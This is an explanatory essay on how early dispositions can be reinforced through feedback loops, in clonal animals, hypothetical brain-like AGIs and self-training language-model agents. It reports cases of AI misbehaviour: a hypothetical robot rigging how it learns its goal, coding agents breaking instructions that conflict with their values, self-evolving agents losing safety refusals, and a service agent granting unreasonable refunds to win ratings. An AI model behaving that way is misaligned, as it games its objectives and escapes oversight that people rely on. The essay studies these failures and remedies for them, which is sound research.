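Suppose chance adds a variance of 1 among clones each week, and 80 per cent of each animal's deviation from the average carries over to the next week. The variance is 1 after the first week, 1.64 after the second and 2.05 after the third, and it levels off at 2.78. If feedback between the animals and their surroundings raises the carry-over to 90 per cent, the variance is 1, 1.81 and 2.47 after the same weeks and levels off at 5.26. Because differences grow even without feedback, researchers who want to detect it have to compare animals that can act on their surroundings with animals that cannot.

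In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical female mice in enriched housing for three months and another 40 in standard cages. The mice in enriched housing varied more, but only on some of the measured characteristics. This supports the idea that limited choice keeps individuals alike, and that feedback can start from chance alone. But enriched housing offers more stimulation as well as more choice, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

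Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) got a different result in fish. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, they studied the Amazon molly, whose offspring are clones. They isolated some fish in highly standardised tanks at birth and others after 7 or 28 days in company. The fish isolated at birth differed substantially in behaviour, although the researchers had expected them to be nearly alike. Extra time with other fish did not change the amount of variation.

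In *Author Correction* (2026), the team explained that it had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish, an error that commenters had pointed out on a website for scientific criticism. The main findings stayed the same when the team repeated the analysis with the right sizes.

The mollies therefore did not need other fish to become different. Small accidents of development before or just after birth may have been enough. Feedback is possible even in an empty tank, since a fish that happens to swim more gets more practice at swimming, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation. Clones can become different without such feedback, and the Swedish twins raise the related problem that differences between people can also persist without it.

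## How a continually learning AGI could reinforce its early dispositions

A machine that keeps learning from situations it picks itself could end up in the same kind of loop as a person who chooses her own jobs and friends. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Heritability: Five Battles*, studies a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that can do whatever people can do by thinking and learns by the same principles as the brain. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots work differently, because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text, so his account does not apply to them directly.

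### A fixed reward function and learned values

Byrnes starts from reinforcement learning, in which a learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever brings it reward. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the brain's reward function sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, beneath the cortex. It scores experiences, for example pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from this reward function. He thinks the cortex learns from scratch during a person's life. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think instead that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex.

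The reward function of a brain-like AGI would be code that programmers could write however they wanted. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains that two learning processes would run side by side, one that learns facts and one that changes desires. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your picture of the world but not your desires. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, however, you will want to do it again, and if you become depressed, you may stop wanting things that you used to enjoy.

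This second process trains the value function, the learned part of the AGI that predicts reward and so makes some plans appealing and others not. In a brain-like AGI, the closest equivalent to a personality trait would be a lasting pattern in the value function, such as a preference for working alone. Training would continue throughout the AGI's working life, so it could still gain or lose such preferences in its tenth year of service.

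### Once round the loop

Suppose a kitchen company runs an AGI that chooses each morning whether to talk to customers or draw plans alone.

1. The value function predicts a reward of 0.5 for a day of drawing and only 0.1 for a day with customers, because the AGI's first customer was rude.
2. Drawing has the higher prediction, so the AGI draws.
3. The reward function gives the day 0.6.
4. The value function moves its prediction for drawing towards 0.6, which makes drawing a little more appealing the next morning.

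The last step follows a simple rule:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (reward − old prediction)

Here α is the learning rate, the share of each error that the learner corrects. Full versions of the rule also count the later rewards that a situation leads to. If α is 0.5, the prediction for drawing rises from 0.5 to 0.55 on the first day and to 0.575 on the second. The prediction for customers stays at 0.1 because the AGI never meets another customer. An ordinary day with customers would have brought a reward of 1.0.

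A second AGI with identical code might have a polite first customer, predict a reward of 0.7 for serving customers, choose that work every day and end up predicting 1.0. In this example of path dependence, the two AGIs have the same reward function and the same options, but they settle into different work because their first customers behaved differently.

So far the loop has only preserved a preference. The predicted reward for drawing cannot rise above 0.6, because the reward function gives no more than that. For the preference to deepen, as the corresponsive principle requires, time in a setting has to make the setting more rewarding. Practice could do this. After a month of drawing, the first AGI might draw well enough to earn 0.8 a day, while its conversation skills have not improved.

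Neither AGI is trying to stay the same. Byrnes makes a similar point about Carol, who might or might not take cocaine. In his view, it depends on whether the thought "I'm going to do cocaine" appeals to her when it occurs to her, which is separate from whether cocaine would bring her reward later. By contrast, he avoids cigarettes because he foresees that smoking would change what he wants. An AGI could also avoid situations to protect its values, but the loop in the kitchen company does not depend on such foresight.

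### Settling down or getting stuck

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes describes two pictures of how early reinforcement learning (RL) affects later life. In the first, "RL with continuous learning", people learn whatever their innate reward function favours in their current setting, first around their parents, then around their friends, and later in adult society. In the second, "RL learn-then-get-stuck", they learn patterns of thought and behaviour in childhood and keep them for life.

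He thinks the first picture is mostly right for people. They move house, change jobs and fall in love, and so try out many ways of living, at least a little. He calls this "shaking the jar". Even if they never encountered a way of living as children, or found it unpleasant then, they will probably try it eventually and keep it if it suits them. Because reward functions differ between people, partly for genetic reasons, people would end up with different personalities that depend little on how their parents raised them.

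His main evidence is that the effects of parenting on personality largely fade by adulthood. He adds that whole populations change their habits and opinions. He writes that almost everybody in the United States once opposed gay marriage and almost nobody does now. That exaggerates the change, since a large minority still opposes it, but millions of adults did change their minds. He accepts exceptions, including regional accents and some childhood phobias.

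The evidence about parents is strong, but it concerns influences that siblings share. A chance event that happens to only one sibling could still have lasting effects. On Byrnes's account, identical twins should have very similar reward functions. If people always settled into what their reward function favours, identical twins should have nearly the same personality as adults, yet their Big Five scores correlate at only about 0.5. Measurement error and different adult surroundings explain some of the gap. But the part of personality that does not come from genes also becomes more stable with age, which suggests that differences caused by chance persist in some people.

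One reader of Byrnes's post suggested how this could happen without anyone being truly stuck. A person can almost always find a small change that would suit her better, but there are so many ways to live that reaching a very different, better one may take longer than a lifetime.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give early values a larger role in their shard theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses the example of a friend smiling at you. Your brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The strengthened thoughts become a "shard", an influence on decisions that switches on in similar situations.

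The next weekend, the friendship shard favours plans to see the friend. These plans lead to more smiles, which strengthen the shard again. Pope and Turner also describe a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, crawl around looking for it and work out where it might be. Each skill brings the baby more juice. Early values therefore influence which rewards a person gets later, and an activity that no shard favours may never become a value.

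Byrnes also thinks that people learn their values from reward, but his account differs from shard theory over how often the reward function has a chance to correct an early value. In the kitchen company, a few days with customers would correct the AGI's low opinion of them, as in Byrnes's first picture, but its current values keep it at its design work, as in shard theory.

*shard theory is it true for humans*, a critique based on psychology and neuroscience, objects that the theory ignores top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, a man who reads about factory farming may lose his taste for ham, chicken and beef at once, even though he enjoyed his last meal of each. If an AGI could revise its values like this, it might come to prefer customers by thinking about them, without meeting any. How far people's values change this way is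 unclear, but the possibility makes early values less secure than the smile example suggests.

### What decides between the two pictures

If the kitchen AGI talks to customers one day in ten, regardless of what its value function predicts, how soon it comes to prefer this depends on its learning rate and on how rewarding talking to customers actually is.

| Learning rate | Reward for a day with customers | Days with customers before it prefers them | Total days |
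|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 16 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 47 | 470 |

If the AGI never talks to customers, it never changes, whatever the other numbers are. Exploration therefore matters most, and Byrnes uses it to explain why some childhood influences last in people. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, he points out that an adult has lived for about 200,000 hours, which is enough time to have tried being dishonest, vain or antisocial and kept whichever felt good. But people can easily go through life without trying needlework or hearing of Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana.

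About one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco. A child who grows up there is far more likely to live there as an adult, because she knows the place and has learnt how to get by. Her parents have "seeded" the idea of living there, though they have not made her want to. Byrnes explains party affiliation in a similar way. People often take their party from the place where they grew up, then find a faction within it that suits them. A 2012 study by Hatemi and McDermott found that the home strongly influences which party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are.

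He also applies this to birth order. In a survey of an online community he belongs to, 72 per cent of the respondents with exactly one sibling were the older child, although birth order has little or no effect on personality. He suggests that younger children copy the more ordinary hobbies of their older siblings, which leaves them less time to discover unusual ones. If this guess is right, it is another case where early experience has a lasting effect on which of many obscure niches a person finds, but much less effect on broad traits that everyday life tests constantly.

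If the same holds for AGIs, an AGI's general tendencies, such as how sociable or cautious it is, would depend mainly on its reward function. Its favourite tools, subjects and colleagues would depend more on which ones it happened to encounter first. However, a tendency is well tested only if the AGI has had the chance to act on it. For example, an AGI that spent a year working at a kitchen company would have many chances to learn whether politeness is rewarded, but perhaps no chance to learn whether seizing power is.

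A fast learner corrects an old mistake sooner, as the table shows, but it can also make a new one from a single bad day. With a learning rate of 0.5, the AGI in the first row predicts 0.775 for customers after two good days. If an angry customer then makes a day worth nothing, the prediction falls to 0.39 and the AGI goes back to drawing. Because it then avoids customers, this mistake lasts longer than one about work it keeps doing. With a rate of 0.05, the same day would lower the prediction only from 0.775 to 0.74.

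Some reactions hardly change with experience. When the idea of a spider alarms someone, the alarm comes from her own prediction, but she experiences it as proof that spiders are alarming. Byrnes thinks that even meeting thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct this, so that only carefully planned exposure therapy helps. An AGI could have the same problem if its programmers let its predictions trigger its reactions.

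The reward function matters partly because it determines how much better one activity is than another. If customers are only slightly better than drawing, as in the last two rows, an early preference for drawing lasts longer, but the AGI also loses less reward by keeping it.

Careful early training could give an AGI good habits, but these would fade along with bad ones if the AGI came to fit its reward function closely. Byrnes's main worry about such AGIs is that the reward function will contain errors. If it rewards human approval, for example, an AGI might learn to extort approval by kidnapping people's families. But if an AGI's early values last, they may be hard to predict, because they may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers that started its training. Byrnes raises this mainly about AGIs that deliberately lock in their own desires, and he calls it a minor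 danger because people could still make some guesses.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma about whether to fix certain values in an AGI. If programmers don't, nobody can work out what it will want after radical changes in technology. If they do, they rule out moral progress and build something brittle. The paper leans towards leaving values open, partly because humanity already lives that way.

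### When the agent also learns what counts as reward

Byrnes's AGI has a fixed reward function and learns only what leads to reward. In some other designs, the agent has to learn what the reward function is, for example by watching what people do. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do this while acting on what they have learnt so far. The paper shows that such an agent may manipulate its own learning, refuse to learn, "learn" things it already knows, or even choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering.

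An invented example shows how this can happen. A household robot thinks the family is equally likely to want a tidy kitchen or a home-cooked dinner. Tidying earns 10 points if the family wants tidiness, and cooking, which is harder, earns 4 if the family wants dinner. The wrong choice earns nothing. Before it starts, the robot may give up 1 point to ask either the mother, who knows what the family wants, or the father, who always says "tidiness". It takes the answer as final.

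| What the robot does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Asks nobody and tidies | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Asks the mother and does what she says | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6 |
| Asks the father and tidies | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The robot judges its work by whatever goal it ends up with, so it asks the father. It learns nothing from asking, because it already knew what he would say. Tidying without asking would have scored one point more, whichever goal was right.

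Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Asking the mother is unriggable because her answers leave the odds even on average, whereas asking the father makes tidiness certain. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the agent learns the reward function by learning facts about the world, such as the fact about the family that the mother's answer reports. If the robot could instead choose which of two fair coins would settle the question, it could not shift the odds, but the result would depend on its choice rather than on what the family wanted.

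The robot asks the father because it has calculated that his answer will lead to more reward. A robot that found the father more pleasant to talk to would also ask him, and would end up with the same goal, so the unintended loop can do the same damage as deliberate rigging. A fixed reward function protects Byrnes's AGI from this kind of rigging, but not from a milder version of refusing to learn. The kitchen AGI, for example, never finds out what customers are like because it never meets them.

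### Where an AGI differs from a person

Byrnes warns that human drives have always come with a human body, culture and pace of life, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour in an AGI. No brain-like AGI exists yet to observe, so we can only reason about how each difference would affect the loop.

By itself, thinking faster only makes the loop settle sooner, in the same place. An AGI that had experiences a hundred times as fast as a person would go through twenty years of them in about ten weeks. A change that parents and friends would notice in a person over a decade could be over before the AGI's operators held their next review. Speed also makes the loop somewhat stronger, because people cannot speed up their replies. While waiting for a customer to answer, a fast AGI would have a great deal of time for activities it chose itself.

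An AGI might also run for much longer than a human lives, which would give chance events more time to change its values, provided that it keeps meeting new situations. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, expects an AGI's values to change as it learns, and warns that its "factory settings" for good behaviour could become diluted. That is closer to Byrnes's first picture than to a loop that preserves early values.

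A child starts learning from scratch, but a company could copy an AGI together with everything it has learnt. Suppose an AGI comes to avoid customers if its first one is rude, and one in five first customers is rude. If the company trains a thousand AGIs separately, about two hundred of them will avoid customers. If it trains one and copies it a thousand times, there is a one in five chance that all the copies will. Copying does not strengthen the feedback loop within any single AGI, but it can give a whole workforce a disposition that one AGI acquired by chance.

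Copies could also weaken the loop by sharing what they learnt. If a thousand copies each spent one day in ten with customers, together they would gain about a hundred days of customer experience every day, and even the slowest learner in the table would need only 47. This works only if the copies try different things. A thousand copies that all prefer drawing and talk mostly to one another could strengthen that shared preference, like the impulsive teenagers who make friends with other impulsive teenagers.

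**Range of choice.** An AGI that was free to choose its own work could have far more options than a person, who needs a wage and lives in one town. It could also leave a disappointing situation within seconds. The reserved man in the kitchen showroom might become more outgoing because his mortgage keeps him there, but such an AGI would have no similar pressure to stay. This freedom strengthens the loop by letting the agent's surroundings match its values more closely (a higher b in the loop equations). It would not make the agent explore more widely, because having more places to choose from also means having more towns like Churubusco.

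An AGI whose owner assigned every task would have less choice than an employee, so its choices would reinforce its early dispositions only weakly. They would still have some effect, because the AGI would decide which sources to read, whom to consult and which parts of a task to dwell on. Scarr and McCartney made the same point about two children in one classroom.

**Programmers write an AGI's reward function**, and this difference could strengthen or weaken the loop. It is also the difference that people control most directly. Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene. A reward for novelty would push an AGI out of its niche, although he thinks a curiosity drive makes an AGI's motives harder to align with what people want. A reward for doing a task well would strengthen the loop, because practice would make the familiar task earn more reward than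 an unfamiliar one.

People also have drives that interrupt one another. A programmer who loves working alone still gets hungry, bored and lonely, and when she is lonely she goes out to see people, even if she hadn't planned to. Byrnes sees no use for loneliness, play or love in making an AGI safe. Leaving them out may be sensible for other reasons, but it would remove some of the drives that interrupt people's habits. An AGI that never tired of drawing kitchens would be more likely to get stuck in that habit than a person with the same preference.

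**Weaker social checks.** Other people often push back against a person's traits, as when teachers draw out quiet pupils. Byrnes's notes on social drives include an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist about whether such resistance would work on a very capable AGI. The pessimist says that people stay honest partly because they can always imagine being caught, whereas a sufficiently clever AGI could find lies that nobody would discover. The pessimist also says that people who lack social contact, or who have unchecked power over others, tend to become unstable or behave badly. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had a great deal of power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional correction by others, programmers might be able to remove that need in an AGI. One politician is weak evidence, and nobody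 has shown that such a change is possible.

If the AGI could also choose whom it dealt with, it could strengthen the loop by drifting away from people who disagreed with it, because their company brought less reward. Even people who stayed in touch would have limited influence. Byrnes compares a parent's praise, which a child may hear a few times a day, with the pleasure of a defiant thought, which could come 3,000 times a day and always rewards exactly that thought. A supervisor who commented on an AGI's work each evening would be in much the same position as the parent.

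Unlike parents, engineers can restore an earlier version of the AGI. This would undo the loop's effects since then, as long as someone noticed the change and the engineers still controlled the machine. The change could be hard to notice, because an AGI that had stopped seeing customers might still design excellent kitchens.

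## What experiments with artificial learners show

Researchers can test the loop on artificial agents in ways that are impossible with people, because they can copy a learner, replay its experiences or restart it from scratch. A full test would check for a selection effect, a socialisation effect and the match between them that the corresponsive principle requires. Most experiments test only one of the three.

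### Agents that gather their own data

Reinforcement learning always involves some selection. A program that learns a video game by playing it trains on its own games, so the way it plays determines what it can learn.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that early experience can hamper later learning in artificial agents. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. The learning program normally adjusts itself once for every step in the simulation. In one run, the team paused after 100 steps, made the program adjust itself 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. The robot never recovered, even after almost a million more steps.

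The team tested whether niche-picking could explain this, since a robot that keeps falling over mostly collects experience of falling over. They took a program that performed poorly because it had adjusted itself nine times per step, and gave its stored experiences to a fresh copy, which soon ran almost as well as possible. The experiences were good enough, but the first program could no longer learn from them. In a different task, a stuck agent reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts and still learnt nothing.

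This is strong evidence that early experience changes a learner, but it suggests that the robot's choice of experiences did not keep it stuck. The kitchen AGI had the opposite problem, because it learnt readily but never met another customer. Nikishin and colleagues expected each problem to worsen the other, since an agent that performs badly also collects worse data.

According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since shifted their explanation from overfitting to early data toward measurable faults in the network, such as units that have stopped responding. *AltNet* (2025) uses the term "plasticity loss" for the gradual decline in an agent's ability to adapt, and notes that its precise cause is still unknown.

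The effect of early training also depends on the size of the network. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports on language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Heavy early training on one kind of data made the smaller models worse at learning another kind. The larger models were less affected, apparently because they used partly different units for the later material.

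These studies concern loss of the ability to learn, which is not a disposition, so they cannot show whether dispositions deepen. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, came closer by simulating creatures that eat, trade and reproduce in a small artificial world. Each creature inherits from its mother a set of numbers that determine how rewarding it finds various behaviours, and it passes on to its offspring a version that its experience has modified.

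The population came to value some helpful behaviours more and abandoned a harmful one that the creatures had at first found rewarding. Experience therefore changed what the creatures wanted, but whether a behaviour grew or disappeared depended on how well it served them, not on whether they already favoured it. The changes also happened between generations, and creatures that behaved poorly could starve before having offspring, so natural selection may explain part of the result.

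### What language-model agents choose

A language model may have preferences, but for most models these do not affect later training unless people let them. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that human experts choose and prepare the training data, and that a model learns essentially nothing after its release.

Developers have published tests of their models' task preferences, beginning with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In these tests, a trained model chooses between tasks. They can reveal a disposition that would produce a selection effect, but the model does not learn from the task it picks.

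In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three agent systems, built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to each improve a small language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding. Over five rounds, each agent searched a public library for datasets, picked some, trained the small model on them and read its test scores.

The team measured the overlap between the datasets used in two runs by dividing the number used in both by the number used in either. Two runs of the same agent overlapped by 0.24 on average, and two runs of different agents by 0.07. If each run used ten datasets, two runs of the same agent would share about four, and two runs of different agents about one. Runs of the same agent overlapped no more when they trained the same small model (0.23) than when they trained different ones (0.25). The choices therefore seem to reflect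 the agent more than the needs of the model it was training.

The agents also added fewer new datasets in later rounds. This could reflect settling into a niche, or they may have needed less new data because the pool carried over between rounds. In 24 of 45 cases, the final model scored lower than the one from the agent's best round. The study is good evidence of a selection effect, but the agents were training another model rather than themselves, so it could not test whether their choices changed their own dispositions.

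Dispositions can also influence which instructions an agent follows. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests in which a coding agent's instructions conflicted with something it valued, such as security. Agents were more likely to break instructions that went against their values, and pressure from their surroundings and a long working history also contributed to violations. The agents' behaviour changed during the task without any change to their underlying networks.

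### How learning from experience changes them

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training material. It read a short passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and trained on those notes. The researchers then asked it questions without showing it the passage again, and rewarded the kinds of notes that had improved its answers.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
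|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| Its own notes, before any reward for good notes | 39.7% |
| Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| Its own notes, after reward for good notes | 47.0% |

In a second test, on eight abstract puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and how to set up its own training. Its success rate rose from 20 per cent to 72.5 per cent after it practised making these choices. But when it trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

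This is a clear socialisation effect, and the model became better at producing it. However, the researchers chose the passages and puzzles, and they deliberately strengthened the model's habit of writing good notes by rewarding it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) mentions that a model could in principle also collect its own data, but the model in that study, too, only wrote training data and chose settings.

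Learning from experience can also change dispositions that nobody meant to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models and agents before and after they had updated themselves in various ways. One coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary software problems and kept notes on what had worked, with no change to its network. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand but only 54.4 per cent when it could use its notes, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

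The experience changed the agent a great deal, but not in the way the corresponsive principle predicts. The researchers assigned the software problems, so the agent's willingness to refuse had not led it to them.

Shao and colleagues also tested Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. This comes close to the full loop, because the model learns from the tasks it sets and then sets more. The model's safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The team did not measure whether the model increasingly set itself the kinds of problem it already favoured.

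SEAgent, a system that operates a computer, concentrates its training on tasks it has recently failed, which is the reverse of niche-picking. After training, it had still lost some of its caution and carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused. So a system's behavior can drift even when the system doesn't choose tasks that suit it.

Training can also have different effects on identical models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether each answer is right. When the task is new to a model, this training changes the language it uses to write out its reasoning. Models that started from the same network and trained on the same task changed in different ways. As with the cloned fish, small chance differences could explain this without any feedback.

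### Whether the change deepens the disposition

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems improved mostly on the problems they could already solve. This pattern in abilities resembles the corresponsive principle in personality.

The team measured "coverage", the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on an easy problem from 60 to 90 per cent and lowers it on a hard one from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The model looks better in ordinary use, because its average success rate on a single attempt rises from about 30 to 45 per cent. But its chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 47 to 6 per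 cent, so the range of problems it can solve has narrowed.

Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this with a small image-recognition network, where they could control what it learnt first. They showed it some classes of image far more often than others, then rewarded it for correct answers. Its coverage shrank, but the coverage of a network without the early training did not. They attribute this to training making small adjustments to what a network has already learnt instead of changing how it represents the images.

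When a model learns from its own answers, what it already does well influences what it learns next. But researchers supply the problems, and a model can be good at a type of problem without preferring it.

The fullest example of the loop in these studies is a customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed through 100 rounds with simulated customers. It stored its past conversations and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the team tested it on ten questions. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with high ratings.

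Here the agent evoked a reaction that made it more likely to act the same way again. But the evidence comes from one model and one series of customers, and we cannot tell whether the first refund reflected a disposition or was a fluke. The researchers would have had to rerun the agent from round 50 with a customer who gave it a low rating.

### An experiment that would close the loop

None of these experiments measures whether a system's original leanings grow stronger as it repeatedly picks its own tasks and trains on them. Someone may have run such an experiment, since many groups work on self-training agents. Most of the parts already exist. The agents in ParetoRSI-Gym choose training data, and Zweiger and colleagues' model trains on data it has written. Researchers would need to combine these two abilities in a single system.

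Researchers could start with many copies of one model and train half to lean slightly towards coding and half towards writing. Some copies of each kind would then choose their own tasks from a menu, while others would get tasks by lottery, as the American students got roommates. Every copy would train on the tasks it did. After each round, the researchers would measure how much more often the coding-leaning copies prefer coding than the writing-leaning copies do. Suppose this gap starts at 10 percentage points.

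| Gap later, if copies choose | Gap later, with a lottery | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | Choosing deepens the leaning |
| 10 | 4 | Choosing only maintains the leaning |
| 25 | 25 | Training deepens the leaning, whoever picks the tasks |
| 4 | 4 | The leaning fades, whoever picks the tasks |

Each group would need many copies, because identical models can come to differ by chance. The preference test should also include kinds of tasks that no copy has trained on. Otherwise the experiment might detect only a habit, not a general disposition.

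Forgetting would complicate the results. A copy that always codes might forget how to write, which would make coding even more rewarding by comparison. The researchers could test for this by giving some copies regular practice at both tasks, whichever they chose.

### What has worked against drift

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for the problems they found. They told agents to treat their memories as references, not rules. When an agent generated several answers and picked one, they told it to consider safety in its choice. The table shows the share of unsafe outcomes, so lower is better.

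| Agent | Before it changed | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes on past work | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Service agents with memories of past feedback | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Coding system that had optimised its workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies undid only about 20 to 40 per cent of the increase. Extra safety training for a model that had trained on problems it had generated itself also helped only a little, raising its score on one safety test from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. All these systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond differently.

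Resets have worked better against plasticity loss. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of an agent's network, or sometimes the whole network, to random values but kept the agent's stored experiences. Performance dropped briefly and then usually recovered or improved. Typical scores rose by 26 per cent on a set of 26 Atari games and by 31 and 34 per cent for two methods of controlling simulated robots. When the team also deleted the stored experiences, performance was much worse.

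A reset of this kind would not help an agent that had avoided part of the world. If engineers reset the kitchen AGI and retrained it on its own records, those records would contain hundreds of days of drawing and one rude customer. Resets are not always enough even for plasticity loss. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) warns that more frequent resets can make the primacy bias worse, and reports better results from also making the agent rely less on old data or enlarging its network.

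Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, adapted resets to language models. They first showed that a model that trained 200 times on one small batch of mathematics problems did not recover when it trained on the rest. Their remedy moves the model part of the way back to where it started:

new model = α × current model + (1 − α) × initial model

If α is 0.8, each reset removes a fifth of the distance between the model and its starting point. This works like the pull towards a set point in the loop equations, except that engineers choose its strength. Liu and colleagues report that resets, together with a changing mixture of old and new data, improved results in mathematics and general reasoning. They did not test whether the same pull would keep a model's values stable, and the pull would weaken useful learning along with harmful drift.

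Giving a system more varied tasks also has a drawback. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, training on hard problems extended a model's abilities the most, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. Mixing hard and easy problems did not prevent this, because the model learnt mostly from the easy ones. An agent may therefore need more practice with unfamiliar tasks than an even mixture would provide.

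Developers can also try to settle a model's values early through the data they choose. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the opinions that models express on topics such as immigration through two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate example answers, and different sets of examples gave the same model different opinions. In the second, it learns which of two answers people prefer, and this changed its opinions very little. Early training can therefore have a lasting effect, at least under the kinds of later training tested. But developers usually choose the first-stage examples to teach a model to follow instructions, so the examples may also give it opinions the developers never intended.
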